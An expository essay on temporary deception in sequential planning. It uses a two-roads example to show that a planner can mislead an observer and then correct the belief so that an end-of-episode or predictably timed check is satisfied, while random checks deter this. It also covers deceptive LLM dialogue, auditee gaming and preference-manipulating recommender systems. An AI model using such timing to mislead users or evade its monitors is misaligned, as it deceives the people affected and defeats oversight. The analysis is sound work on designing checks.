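# Temporary False Beliefs and the Timing of Corrections in Sequential Planning

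## A planner, an observer and a rule against false beliefs

Sequential planning, a topic in decision theory and computer science, is the process of choosing actions over several steps when each action affects what later ones can achieve. A planner often has an observer, such as a person working beside a robot or someone who gives a software agent a task and receives its reports. The observer's beliefs affect how the observer acts, and those actions affect how well the plan turns out. The planner can therefore have a reason to influence those beliefs, and sometimes to make them false.

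A planner can give an observer a false belief, gain from what the observer does while holding it, and correct the belief before the interaction ends. Temporary false beliefs are hard to handle with any rule against deception, because the rule has to specify when the belief is checked, and the belief may be false at one time and true at another.

The planner is the agent that chooses actions and messages over several steps and knows something the observer does not. The observer watches the planner, forms beliefs and acts on them. An episode is one complete run, from step 0 to the last step, T, and a trajectory is the full ordered record of its states, actions, messages and beliefs. A correction is an act by which the planner reveals the truth to the observer after the observer has formed a false belief.

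### Planning when some facts are hidden

The standard model of sequential planning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it with four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for each current state and action, and a reward function that gives the expected immediate reward for each action in each state. The next state and the reward depend on the current state and action but not on any earlier history, which is called the Markov property.

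A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Many versions use a discount factor to give later rewards less weight, but there is little need for one with only a few steps. When the number of steps is fixed, the best policy usually changes as the end approaches, because on the last step the agent only has to maximise that step's reward, while on earlier steps it also has to consider the state its action will lead to.

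An ordinary MDP assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. Under partial observability, the agent has to infer the state from observations, such as sensor readings, whose probabilities depend on the state. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building where one corridor looks much like another. The robot shouldn't simply act as if it were in the most likely location, because when it is badly lost it may do better to look for a landmark first. So they represent its belief as a probability distribution over every state it might be in.

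The agent then updates its belief using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability it gave each state before the observation by the probability of seeing that observation in that state, then rescales the results to add up to one. In a small example from the same work, a robot stands somewhere in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal and the other three look identical. At first, the robot considers those three equally likely. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west, and it does not see the goal. Its belief in the first, second and fourth squares is now 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second attempt with the same result, the figures are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Not seeing the goal is also evidence, so the robot has become fairly confident that it is in the fourth square even though it has seen only blank squares.

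The updated distribution contains all the information from past observations that is relevant to the present state, so the agent can discard the history. This method is still in use. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) adds it to planners built on language models and shows that Bayesian updating is the only update rule that satisfies four axioms.

### How an observer learns from actions and messages

In the robot's case, the planner holds the belief. When there is an audience, the relevant belief is the observer's, and it concerns something the planner already knows, such as its destination. The observer infers this from what the planner does and says.

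Miura and Zilberstein (2024), in *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, give a model in which an observer learns from both actions and messages. The observer considers several types of planner, for instance one for each possible destination, and uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs based on how probable the latest action and message would be for each type. It assumes that the planner is roughly rational, so the better a step serves the planner's goal, the more likely the planner is to take it. It also assumes that the planner sends a correct message with one fixed probability, sends an incorrect message with another, and otherwise stays silent.

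The paper's example is a maze with five possible goals, A to E. The planner moves north-east, which would be a poor move towards B or D, so the observer comes to think those two less likely. A, C and E remain equally likely. One message then counts against E and a second counts against A, which leaves C. The planner could have sent the first message at the start, but that message was also consistent with D, so the planner waits until its movements have made D unlikely. Even a helpful planner therefore has to decide when to send a message as well as what to put in it.

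The observer updates its beliefs using its own model of the planner, which may be wrong, and a planner that knows the model can act in ways it does not predict. Gmytrasiewicz (2020), in *How to Do Things with Words*, allows for this by separating how well informed a speaker is from how sincere the speaker is. In one of his examples, a friend who has checked the weather tells you that it is 45 degrees Fahrenheit outside, and you leave the hotel in a warm coat and hat to find that it is 60. The false belief lasts only until you reach the street, but that is long enough for the prank to work. In Gmytrasiewicz's framework, the friend chooses what to say by the same calculation as any other action, weighing the fun of the prank against the chance that you will retaliate later.

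Some observers protect themselves by reasoning about what the speaker wants. The simplest kind, a naive observer, assumes that the planner is usually truthful and does not reason about its motives. Gmytrasiewicz describes a similar "literal listener" that has no model of the speaker and averages the content of a message with its prior belief, giving the message a fixed weight.

### Planning over someone else's belief

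A planner that wants to influence an observer has to track both the state of the world and the observer's present belief. The usual method is to treat the pair as one larger state. Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Deception in Optimal Control*, do this with a "belief-induced reward", which depends on the observer's belief as well as on the planner's state and action. If the observer's next belief depends only on the present situation and the planner's latest action, the enlarged problem is again an MDP, and the standard methods solve it. The best policy then depends on the state, the belief and the step.

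In their example, robbers move across a grid towards one of three banks, watched by police who do not know which bank is the target. The robbers gain 10 for each step they spend at the target while the police believe the target is another bank, and lose 10 for each step there while the police are right. The police revise their belief by a crude rule, switching with some fixed probability to a bank that the robbers' last move brought closer. The robbers can then do better by setting off towards the wrong bank and turning late. The turn reveals their target, but it may leave the police very little time to change their minds, and the false belief only has to last while the robbers are at the target.

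Later work has kept this construction and varied the assumptions. *A unifying framework for observer-aware planning and its complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) introduced the observer-aware MDP as a simpler alternative to interactive models, in which agents reason about one another's reasoning. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) still uses a reward of Ornik and Topcu's form. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) is the closest to the problem here. Its planner sees the whole state, while the observer sees only part of it. The planner also sees whatever the observer sees, so it can work out the observer's belief at every step and influence it. Large problems of this kind can be very hard to solve exactly, but one with three or four steps can be solved by hand.

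Some language models not built specifically for planning also have this ability. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to produce particular beliefs in simulated characters by moving people and objects between rooms, without verbal persuasion. GPT-5, since overtaken by newer models, succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only model to outperform the human participants. Both people and models found false beliefs harder to produce than true ones, probably because the planner has to keep the character from seeing anything that would reveal the truth. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about one-sixth as high on tasks with a false belief as on tasks with only true ones.

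### Two roads

In a small example of the timing problem, exactly one of two roads, north and south, is open. The planner knows it is the north road. The observer does not know, and initially assigns each road a 50% chance of being open.

At step 1 the planner may say "south", stay silent, or show a verifiable record of which road is open. At step 2 the observer commits irrevocably to a road and receives 10 if it is open and 0 if it is not. Step 2 is the decision point, the step at which the observer takes an action that affects its own payoff. At step 3 the planner may show the record if it has not already done so, and the episode ends. The observer learns the outcome only after the episode ends, so at step 3 only the record can change its belief. The planner gains 6 if the observer takes the blocked road and loses 1 for showing the record at any step.

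The belief error, written e_t, is the probability that the observer puts on the false alternative at step t. Here that is its probability that the south road is the open one, so e_0 = 0.5. The observer is naive and treats the message "south" as 90% reliable, meaning that it thinks the planner is nine times as likely to say "south" when the south road is open as when it is blocked. Bayes' rule gives

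e_1 = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

Gmytrasiewicz's literal listener would reach the same figure if it gave the message a weight of 0.8. The naive observer learns nothing from silence, because it treats silence as equally likely whichever road is open.

Suppose the planner says "south". At step 2 the observer expects 9 from the south road and 1 from the north road, so it takes the south road and gets 0. If the planner then shows the record, the belief error drops to zero, and the sequence of belief errors for "mislead, then correct" is 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, 0. If the planner says nothing, the observer has no reason to prefer either road and picks one at random, so it takes the blocked road half the time.

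| What the planner does | Belief error at steps 0 to 3 | Planner's payoff | Observer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "south", never corrects | 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 6 | 0 |
| Says "south", shows the record at step 3 | 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 0 |
| Stays silent throughout | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 3 on average | 5 on average |
| Shows the record at step 1 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | −1 | 10 |

The open road stays the same throughout. At step 1 the planner changes the observer's belief, so a model that tracked only the roads would omit that change. With no rule in force, the planner says "south" and doesn't correct it, because by step 3 the record would reduce the planner's total from 6 to 5 and bring it no benefit. That reduction is small, but the observer would get an accurate belief too late to use it.

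### The rule as a constraint

One way to discourage this would be to change the planner's rewards, for example by adding a penalty for false messages. A penalty of 2 would reduce the first row to 4, which is still better than the 3 the planner can expect from silence. A penalty of 4 would reduce it to 2, so the planner would stay silent. The penalty needed therefore depends on how much the planner stands to gain, and a planner that stood to gain 20 would still send the false message despite a penalty of 4.

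A constraint instead rules out every policy that breaks it, and the planner chooses the best of those that remain. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue for constraints in machine learning, under which a solution that violates a constraint is inadmissible whatever it scores on the objective. They accept penalties for soft preferences but raise two objections to using them for firm requirements, both relevant to deception. A fixed penalty lets the system violate the requirement in exchange for a gain elsewhere, and, unlike a constraint, it doesn't specify a level that anyone could check. They also give a one-variable problem in which no penalty weight reproduces the constrained answer. Every weight below 1 gives a solution that breaks the limit, and every weight above 1 gives one that stays further within the limit than necessary, which needlessly worsens the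 objective. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains the formal setting for such rules, the constrained MDP, in which one reward function sets the objective and others restrict the policy.

A rule against false beliefs would then limit the belief error, perhaps to some small number. The rule would also have to specify when to measure the error. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, write out the observer's sequence of beliefs along a plan but place conditions only on the last one. This is reasonable in their setting, because the observer receives its observations after the plan has finished, but the observer on the road has to choose at step 2. Measuring at every step is also a problem, because the error is already 0.5 at step 0, before the planner has done anything.

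The sequence 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, 0 can pass or fail the rule, depending on whether the rule applies when the planner speaks, when the observer commits, when the episode ends, or over some or all of these steps taken together.

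## What it means to deceive someone temporarily

A planner that says "south" and shows the record at step 3 leaves the observer with an accurate belief. Whether it has deceived the observer depends on the definition of deception. None of the main philosophical definitions requires the false belief to last for a minimum time. But they disagree about intention, silence and ignorance, which matters for a planner that can choose when to tell the truth.

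### How the definitions treat time

The dictionary defines deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts with this definition and revises it in several steps. The definition is too broad because it would count a white object that looks red in a certain light as a deceiver. It would also count a speaker who announces a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, to a listener who thinks of C. S. Lewis.

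The traditional repair adds knowledge and intention, so that to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. "Deceive" is also a success verb, which means that an attempt to deceive fails unless it produces a false belief, whereas a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it. On this definition, the planner on the two roads deceives the observer at step 1, when its message convinces the observer that the south road is open. Showing the record at step 3 cannot change that, because the definition requires only that the observer held the false belief at some time.

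Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, gives roughly the same definition. His earlier work also covers a speaker who causes someone to persist in a false belief they already have. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan (1977) explain that in such a case the person would have given up the belief without the deceiver's act. Duration does matter to this definition, because the deceiver has to make the belief last longer than it otherwise would, though any extra time is enough.

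Mahon's own definition also requires the deceiver to cause the false belief through evidence. Writing a book that persuades Ben there are vampires in England therefore deceives him, but operating on his brain to produce the same belief does not. Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, argues that a person can intentionally cause a false belief by manipulation without deceiving anyone, and defines deception in terms of communication. Fallis (2024), in *Deceiving versus manipulating*, responds with a definition based on evidence. The choice between these definitions doesn't affect how long the police must stay fooled in Ornik and Topcu's bank robbery example, but it could affect whether the robbers count as deceiving them. The robbers' movement towards the wrong bank gives the police evidence but may not communicate anything to them.

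Chisholm and Feehan's full definition is much wider. It includes causing someone to lose a true belief, preventing them from gaining one, and merely allowing any of these to happen, with or without intending it. Suppose the planner stays silent until the observer has chosen a road and then shows the record. This is deception under Chisholm and Feehan's definition, because the planner has let the observer go without a true belief. It is not deception under Carson's or Mahon's, because an observer at 0.5 has no false belief that the planner could have caused or prolonged.

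These definitions mostly treat belief as all or nothing, but the belief error is a probability. Fehige and Wessels (2019), in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, allow for degrees, because a deceiver may strengthen a false belief or weaken a true one. The rise from 0.5 to 0.9 then counts as deception, and we don't need to set a probability at which a suspicion becomes a belief.

A story about the logician Raymond Smullyan illustrates the difference between the act of deceiving and the state of being deceived. On 1 April 1925 his older brother Emile promised to deceive him as never before. Raymond waited all day for a trick, and the deception was that none came. Icard, in *The Surprise Deception Paradox*, divides the day into the time before, during and after the deception, and defines being deceived as a state in which something is true and the person believes it is false.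 Once Emile has explained, Raymond is no longer in that state, but Emile has still deceived him. A rule that checks only the observer's last belief can detect whether the observer is still deceived, but will miss a deception that has already been corrected.

### What the planner knew and intended when it spoke

Suppose that at step 1 the planner has an out-of-date record that lists the south road as open. It says "south" in good faith, receives the current record after the observer has chosen, and shows it at step 3. The observer's belief errors are the same as when the planner lied, and the observer again receives nothing. We therefore cannot distinguish a temporary deception from an honest mistake by the sequence of the observer's beliefs alone, and we also need to know what the planner believed when it spoke.

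English law has long used a similar test. *Tort of Deceit (Collatory Case)*, from the barristers' chambers 33 Bedford Row, quotes Lord Herschell's summary in *Derry v Peek* that fraud requires a false statement made knowingly, without belief in its truth, or without caring whether it is true. An honest mistake meets none of these conditions, however long it lasts. But the planner's knowledge can change during the episode. If the current record arrives before the observer chooses and the planner holds it back until step 3, what began as an honest mistake becomes a false belief that the planner knowingly allows to continue. One must therefore apply the test again at every step where the planner could have spoken.

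Seana Shiffrin, whose account Fehige and Wessels discuss, holds that people can also deceive without intending to, if they fail in a duty of care towards what others believe. Her example is an advertisement that truthfully said hospitals recommend acetaminophen, the pain reliever in Anacin-3, more than any other pain reliever. Readers tended to conclude, wrongly, that hospitals prescribed Anacin-3 more than any other brand. On her account, a planner that never checked the date of its record might also be a deceiver.

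A sincere plan that later changes can also resemble a deception. Traders on electronic markets cancel most of their orders, and a cancelled order may already have affected what others think about supply or demand. In *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit, a US appeals court, ruled on a futures trader who exploited this. His program placed a small order to sell copper futures above the market price, then large orders to buy, which made demand look strong and drew the price up. Once the small order had sold, the program cancelled the large ones and ran the same scheme in reverse to buy the contracts back for less. The whole process took about two-thirds of a second, and Coscia made $1.4 million by repeating it tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks.

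Coscia's lawyers argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so nothing tangible distinguished his intentions from theirs. The court's answer, quoted in Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*, depended on intent when the order is placed. A lawful trader cancels because of some later event, while a spoofer (the market's term for someone who does what Coscia did) never means the order to go through. The evidence of his intent came largely from his trading program. Its designer testified that Coscia had wanted something that would act "like a decoy", and the program cancelled the large orders as soon as anyone began to fill them. On one exchange he traded on 0.5% of his large orders and about 52% of his small ones. A planner's policy can provide the same kind of evidence, because it already specifies at step 1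 what the planner will do at step 3.

Withholding the truth for a while differs from deceiving someone, at least when it leaves the person ignorant rather than wrong. Mahon contrasts not knowing the capital of Estonia with thinking that it is Riga. But Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying and Deception* quotes Carson's exception for cases with a clear expectation, promise or professional duty to tell. A tax adviser who knows of a valuable exemption and doesn't mention it deceives her client. In the two-roads example, a planner that has promised to warn the observer whenever the south road is blocked can deceive it by staying silent, because the observer will take silence to mean that the road is open. It will then choose based on a false belief, and the planner's intention to show the record at step 3 does not help the observer.

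An ambiguous message may leave the belief error at 0.5, so that the observer is uncertain but not wrong. If an observer started at 0.1, nearly sure of the north road, and moved to 0.5 after hearing an argument for the south road, it would have lost a true belief. Only the wider definition counts this as deception. A literally true statement can also deceive. In one of Mahon's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend that week, and she replies that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. Her reply is true, but it implies that she has not seen him, when she had a date with him the night before.

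### Consent, intention and reliance in harder cases

Friends who plan a surprise party usually tell the guest of honour something false, such as that they are busy that evening. They intend the guest to believe it, and the guest relies on it by agreeing to a quiet dinner elsewhere. This is deception under every definition above. Most people accept it anyway, because the friends expect the guest to approve afterwards and could not have asked permission without spoiling the surprise. The guest may not approve, though, if they relied on the falsehood in a way nobody foresaw, say by buying a plane ticket for a weekend that seemed empty. Psychologists who mislead volunteers and then explain the experiment also expect approval afterwards.

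People who watch a magic trick agree to be fooled before it starts. A spectator who thinks the coin is in the magician's left hand has a false belief that the magician intended, but it lasts only until the hand opens, and the spectator loses nothing by being wrong. When a card cheat uses the same sleight of hand in a betting game, the false belief may last no longer, but the players have not agreed to it and they lose money by relying on it.

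In poker, a player with a weak hand may bet heavily, make the opponent fold, and then show the cards. The opponent learns the truth too late to use it, as the observer does at step 3, and showing the cards does not return the pot. If the bluff is acceptable, it was acceptable before the player showed the cards. *The Moral Poker Face* stresses that poker players know bluffing is part of the game, while people in everyday situations do not expect to be bluffed. *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation* describes players as assuming the risk of deception, which they can do without consenting to each lie. But *Honour Among Thieves*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes a player who had to be wrestled to the ground after an opponent lied to him during a hand, and argues that the lie was out of bounds even for poker.

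An army that feints towards one town and attacks another does so without its enemy's consent, and it wants the enemy to rely on the false belief as heavily as possible. The laws of war nevertheless permit feints. They prohibit perfidy, which Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, quoted by the Case Matrix Network, defines as leading the enemy to believe that it is entitled to legal protection, or must give it, with the intention of betraying that confidence. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is therefore unlawful even if the pretence lasts only a minute, while a feint that lasts for days can be lawful. Timing does matter for the crime of misusing enemy flags or uniforms. One element in the Case Matrix Network's guide is that the perpetrator used them while engaged in an attack, and its examples of evidence include captured enemy tanks that still carried enemy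 markings. Removing the markings after the attack would be no defence.

Finally, suppose a fault sets off a fire alarm and the operator announces within a second that there is no fire. Nobody intended the false belief and nobody had time to leave their seat, so on most definitions there was no deception. Chisholm and Feehan's definition does include it because it doesn't require intention. But whether a second is short depends on how fast the audience can act. One firm that traded with Coscia lost $480 in 400 milliseconds.

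### Where the wrong lies

On what might be called the belief view, the wrong of deception is complete once someone has intentionally caused a false belief. Fehige and Wessels give this view some support. They take a person's welfare to be the fulfilment of what that person wants for its own sake, and they argue that most people want not to be mistaken about most things. A false belief is then itself a harm from the moment it forms, even if the victim never finds out, and it may also cause further harm. Because their measure of welfare takes duration into account, a brief false belief would presumably do less harm than a lasting one, but still some.

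The best objection to the belief view comes from cases where the false belief doesn't matter to anyone. Fehige and Wessels themselves imagine a version of the Anacin-3 advertisement whose readers have no curiosity about painkillers and will never base a decision on the mistake. They think that deceiving these readers would be permissible. A defender of the belief view could appeal to a duty of truthfulness that does not depend on anyone's welfare, though Fehige and Wessels think this risks turning truth into a fetish. Or the defender could say that the wrong is real but easily outweighed, as at the surprise party. This second reply is plausible, but it means that consent and consequences settle most of the cases people argue about.

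On the use view, the wrong lies in what the deceiver uses the belief for. This explains why the card cheat is worse than the magician, and why two-thirds of a second was long enough for Coscia. Definitions based on causal models develop the idea by comparing what the observer did with what they would have done otherwise. The best objection is that you can wrong people through beliefs they never act on. Fehige and Wessels discuss a dying novelist, Mary, who secretly makes you promise to have her book published. Suppose you promise without meaning it. She dies content without ever acting on the belief, and you gain nothing from it, yet you seem clearly to have wronged her. The use view also makes the wrong depend on luck. If a storm closed both roads before the observer could choose, then on this view a planner that had said "south" in order to profit would have done nothing wrong. Defenders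 can reply that intending to use the belief is enough, but then the wrong is already done at step 1, before anyone has used the belief.

The two views differ when the correction comes early. Suppose the planner says "south" and then shows the record before the observer chooses. The belief error rises to 0.9 and then falls to zero, and the observer takes the north road and receives its full 10. The planner has already wronged the observer on the belief view, but on the use view it has done so only if it meant to profit from the false belief and then changed its mind.

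## Why a check at the end of an episode allows temporary deception

An end check measures the observer's belief only at the last step of an episode. For the two roads, it might require the final belief error, e_3, to be at most 0.1. The planner can meet this requirement by showing the record at step 3, after the observer has committed to a road. Some published measures also miss false beliefs that are corrected by the end. For example, the "belief misalignment" score in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses only a listener's first and last beliefs.

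### The proposition and its proof

The result has two premises. One is that whether a plan passes depends only on the observer's belief at step T. The other is that, whatever has happened earlier, the planner can still bring that belief within the limit at the last step, and that doing so lowers its total payoff by at most k. Let V be the expected payoff of the best plan with no rule in force, and V_end the expected payoff of the best plan that always passes the check. Then

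V − k ≤ V_end ≤ V.

The upper bound holds because a rule can only remove plans from the planner's choice. The lower bound follows from changing only the last step of the best unrestricted plan. At that step, the planner corrects the observer's belief if it would otherwise fail the check, and follows the original plan if not. The altered plan therefore passes the check on every trajectory. Its payoff is the same as the original's when no correction is needed and at most k lower otherwise, so its expected payoff is at least V − k. The best permitted plan's expected payoff is at least as high.

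Every action before the last step is the same in both plans. The rule therefore sets a price of at most k on the final correction and forbids nothing earlier. With a limit of 0.1, the planner on the two roads has these options:

| Plan | Final belief error | Passes? | Planner's payoff | Observer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "south", never corrects | 0.9 | No | 6 | 0 |
| Says "south", shows the record at step 3 | 0 | Yes | 5 | 0 |
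| Stays silent throughout | 0.5 | No | 3 on average | 5 on average |
| Stays silent, shows the record at step 3 | 0 | Yes | 2 on average | 5 on average |
| Shows the record at step 1 | 0 | Yes | −1 | 10 |

The best unrestricted plan earns 6 and the correction reduces the payoff by 1, so the proposition guarantees the planner at least 5. The rule selects the plan that misleads the observer and then corrects it, which earns exactly 5. The rule therefore reduces the planner's payoff by 1, and the observer still gets nothing. A stricter limit would make no difference, because the record reduces the error to zero. If showing the record reduced the payoff by a larger amount c, the three permitted plans would earn 6 − c, 3 − c and −c, and their order would stay the same because each shows the record once.

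The end check has so little effect because a belief-induced reward can depend on what the observer believes at any step. In the two-road example, the planner's gain depends on the belief at step 2, but the check applies to the belief at step 3. Ornik and Topcu also tested rules that restrict the robbers' route. Barring the robbers from both false banks substantially lowered their average reward, but barring them from only one made almost no difference because they could use the other as a decoy. A constraint reduces deception only if it interferes with the steps that produce the false belief, and an end check does not.

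Sometimes the best deceptive plan already includes the correction. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) describes work by Masters and Sardina on agents that try to hide their destination. They call a step deceptive if the observer thinks some other destination is at least as likely as the real one. Every path has a last deceptive point, and within some distance of the destination deception is no longer worthwhile, so the agent should go straight there. Those final steps reveal the destination, so the best deceptive path may pass a check at the end of the episode unchanged.

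A longer episode also gives the planner more time to benefit from a false belief before it has to correct it. Control theorists study a similar pattern called the turnpike property, named after the fast road a driver takes for most of a long journey, even if it means a detour at either end. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) gives an example in which the best fishing plan brings the density of fish to a particular level, holds it there, and departs from it only near the end. The time spent away from that level has an upper bound that does not depend on the plan's length. If the planner does best while the observer is misled, a condition on the final belief may likewise affect only the last few steps, however long the episode.

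### Checks at several known times

Adding more checks does not necessarily prevent temporary deception. Suppose a decision falls between two checks. If the planner can mislead the observer after the first check and correct the false belief after the decision but before the second check, the observer's belief will be accurate at both checks. The planner may have to correct the belief before every check and perhaps re-create the false belief afterwards. If these actions have costs of at most k and r, respectively, m checks add at most m(k + r) to the plan's total cost.

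The planner cannot always re-create the false belief, because once a conclusive record has made the observer certain about a road, no later message will change its mind. But the planner can mislead it about something else. Suppose the observer travels every day, a different road may be open each day, and the rule checks the observer's belief every evening. If the observer remains naive, the planner can lie each morning, show the record each afternoon once the observer has set off, and earn 5 a day. The observer's belief is accurate at every check, even though there are as many checks as decisions.

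Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, prove a similar result for firms that repeatedly report a figure to an auditor. If the auditor skips even one round and the firm knows which, the firm can misreport in that round, report honestly in the others, and never be caught. They simulated 12 rounds with a firm that overstated its figure by 0.05 only in unaudited rounds, and none of the five audit policies they tried caught it. Under one policy, the auditor would check every later round after finding a suspicious gap, but the firm made sure the auditor never found one. These audits check reports rather than beliefs, but the timing problem is the same.

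Real inspections show the same pattern. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, by Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, finds that US nursing homes reduce their effort after an inspection and increase it as the next one approaches, and that patients' survival rises and falls with that effort. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports a field experiment on fish vendors during a ban on selling hake. Vendors froze fish more often where inspectors came on a predictable schedule than where no inspectors came. Freezing also became more common with experience, rising from 7.2% in the first half of the month to 10% in the second.

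### One check at a random time

Unpredictable visits worked better, reducing the availability of fresh hake on display by about 24 percentage points and of any hake, including hidden or frozen fish, by about 19. Burnat and Davidson found a similar effect when the auditor secretly drew four of the 12 rounds at random. In all 30 simulations, the auditor caught a firm that misreported in every round, after an average of 1.3 rounds. The auditor also always caught a firm that guessed at the schedule, after an average of 2.1 rounds.

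In the two-road example, suppose the rule checks the observer's belief once, at step 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and penalizes the planner by f if the belief error is above 0.5. The planner learns which step was checked only after the episode ends. An observer that has heard nothing has a belief error of exactly 0.5, so the planner is not penalized for silence.

| Plan | Chance of a fine | Planner's expected payoff | With a fine of 4.5 |
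|---|---|---|---|
| Says "south", never corrects | 1 | 6 − f | 1.5 |
| Says "south", shows the record at step 3 | 2/3 | 5 − 2f/3 | 2 |
| Stays silent throughout | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Stays silent, shows the record at step 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Shows the record at step 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Silence beats an uncorrected lie if 3 > 6 − f, and it beats a corrected lie if 3 > 5 − 2f/3. Both conditions reduce to f > 3, so with any fine above 3, silence is the planner's best plan and the observer receives 5 on average instead of nothing. Like the end check, the rule measures the belief only once, but the planner can no longer arrange for the belief to be accurate when it is measured. The planner still has no reason to show the record early, which would give the observer 10.

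This result depends on keeping the timing of the check secret from the planner. If the planner knew the drawn step in advance, it would lie whenever the check fell on step 3 and stay silent otherwise, earning about 3.67 on average. It would also gain from noticing the check as it happened. It could then lie at step 1 and correct the lie only if no check had occurred by the end of step 2, for an expected payoff of (2/3)(6 − f) + (1/3)(5). This is below 3 only if the fine exceeds 4.

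Like the penalty for false messages, the fine has to grow with the stakes. If the planner stood to gain 20, the fine would have to exceed 13.5. The check doesn't need to be random when there is only one decision point and everyone knows when it is. A check fixed at step 2 would deter the lie with the same fine of just over 3, even if the planner knew about the check, because a correction before step 2 would remove the planner's gain.

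Whether random checks are best depends on their purpose. Ball and Knoepfle, in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, study an employer who inspects a worker on a long project and dismisses anyone caught shirking. Random inspections are optimal if the work mainly prevents breakdowns, and predictable ones if it mainly produces breakthroughs. A rule against deception seems closer to preventing breakdowns, since it is meant to prevent harm. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that regular reviews are easier to plan and make it possible to compare a developer's performance over time, but that a predictable schedule gives the developer time to curate documents or influence how staff behave. It suggests combining periodic reviews with others triggered by events.

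### When a late correction is not so easy

The proposition assumes that the planner can always correct the belief cheaply at the end. A high cost weakens the guarantee but, as the rising price of the record showed, does not by itself favour honesty. The planner's choice depends on how much more it costs to correct a lie than to correct ignorance. Suppose that the planner must pay an extra amount d, perhaps as compensation, when it shows the record after lying. The corrected lie then earns 5 − d, while silence followed by the record still earns 2. If d is above 3, the end check leads the planner to stay silent until the observer has chosen.

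The observer may also not believe the correction. Suppose the planner has no record and can only say "north" at step 3, again at a cost of 1, and the observer treats this message as 90% reliable too. After silence, the message reduces the belief error from 0.5 to 0.1, which passes the check. After a lie, the two messages cancel out, so the error falls only from 0.9 to 0.5, which fails, and the planner has no time left to fix it. The planner's best permitted plan is then to stay silent and say "north" at the end, at an average cost of 2. So the end check prevents the lie if corrections are weak enough, and corrections often work imperfectly on people.

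If the observer can reverse its action, a late correction may still be useful to it. Suppose the observer can turn back after seeing the record, which leaves the planner with only 2 of its gain of 6. A lie that is later corrected then earns the planner 1, silence followed by the record earns 0 on average, and early disclosure still earns −1. The planner still prefers to lie, but it gains much less by doing so. If turning back cancels the planner's whole gain, all three plans earn −1, so lying has no advantage.

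A planner that will need the observer's trust later has another reason not to lie, because the observer can see from the record that the message was false. If losing that trust would lower the planner's payoff by more than 3, it does better to stay silent than to lie and then correct the lie. But the observer learns the outcome after the episode anyway, so the same loss would deter an uncorrected lie even without the rule. In this case, the planner's interest in future dealings protects the observer, and the end check adds little.

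*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives an example of this from recommender systems. Clickbait raises a user's engagement at first but disappoints the user and lowers engagement later. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead will avoid it. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason.

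However, a longer horizon protects an observer only if it remembers earlier deceptions. In Ornik and Topcu's simulation, the robbers stay at the target bank until the police realise where they are, take a loss of 10, move towards another bank until the police change their minds, and then return. This works every time because the police keep no record of earlier tricks. Over 2,000 steps, the robbers gain an average of about 3.9 per step, whereas if they went straight to the target and stayed there, they would eventually lose nearly 10 per step.

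### Judging an episode by a person's final preferences

Carroll and colleagues mainly study a related problem, in which a system changes what a person wants and is then judged by the changed preferences. Their model, the dynamic reward MDP, extends an ordinary MDP with a "cognitive state", θ, which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action may change both the world and θ, and each value of θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The person can therefore judge the same event good in one cognitive state and bad in another.

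Someone has to decide which reward function counts. The final-reward objective uses the person's last cognitive state, θ_H, to score every step of the episode:

U = Σ R_{θ_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), summed over t = 0, …, H − 1.

The argument for checking at the end of an episode is that people often judge best in retrospect, but the system can influence the judge. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob as he is now would score this at −100, but the converted Bob would score it at +100. Under the final-reward objective, the system does best to convert him even if the episode lasts only one step, because only the converted Bob's opinion counts. Carroll and colleagues describe this objective as giving the system "carte blanche" to influence people. Scoring each step by Bob's preferences at the time only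 delays the problem. The first step then counts as −100 and each later one as +100, so the system still does best to convert him if the episode has three or more steps.

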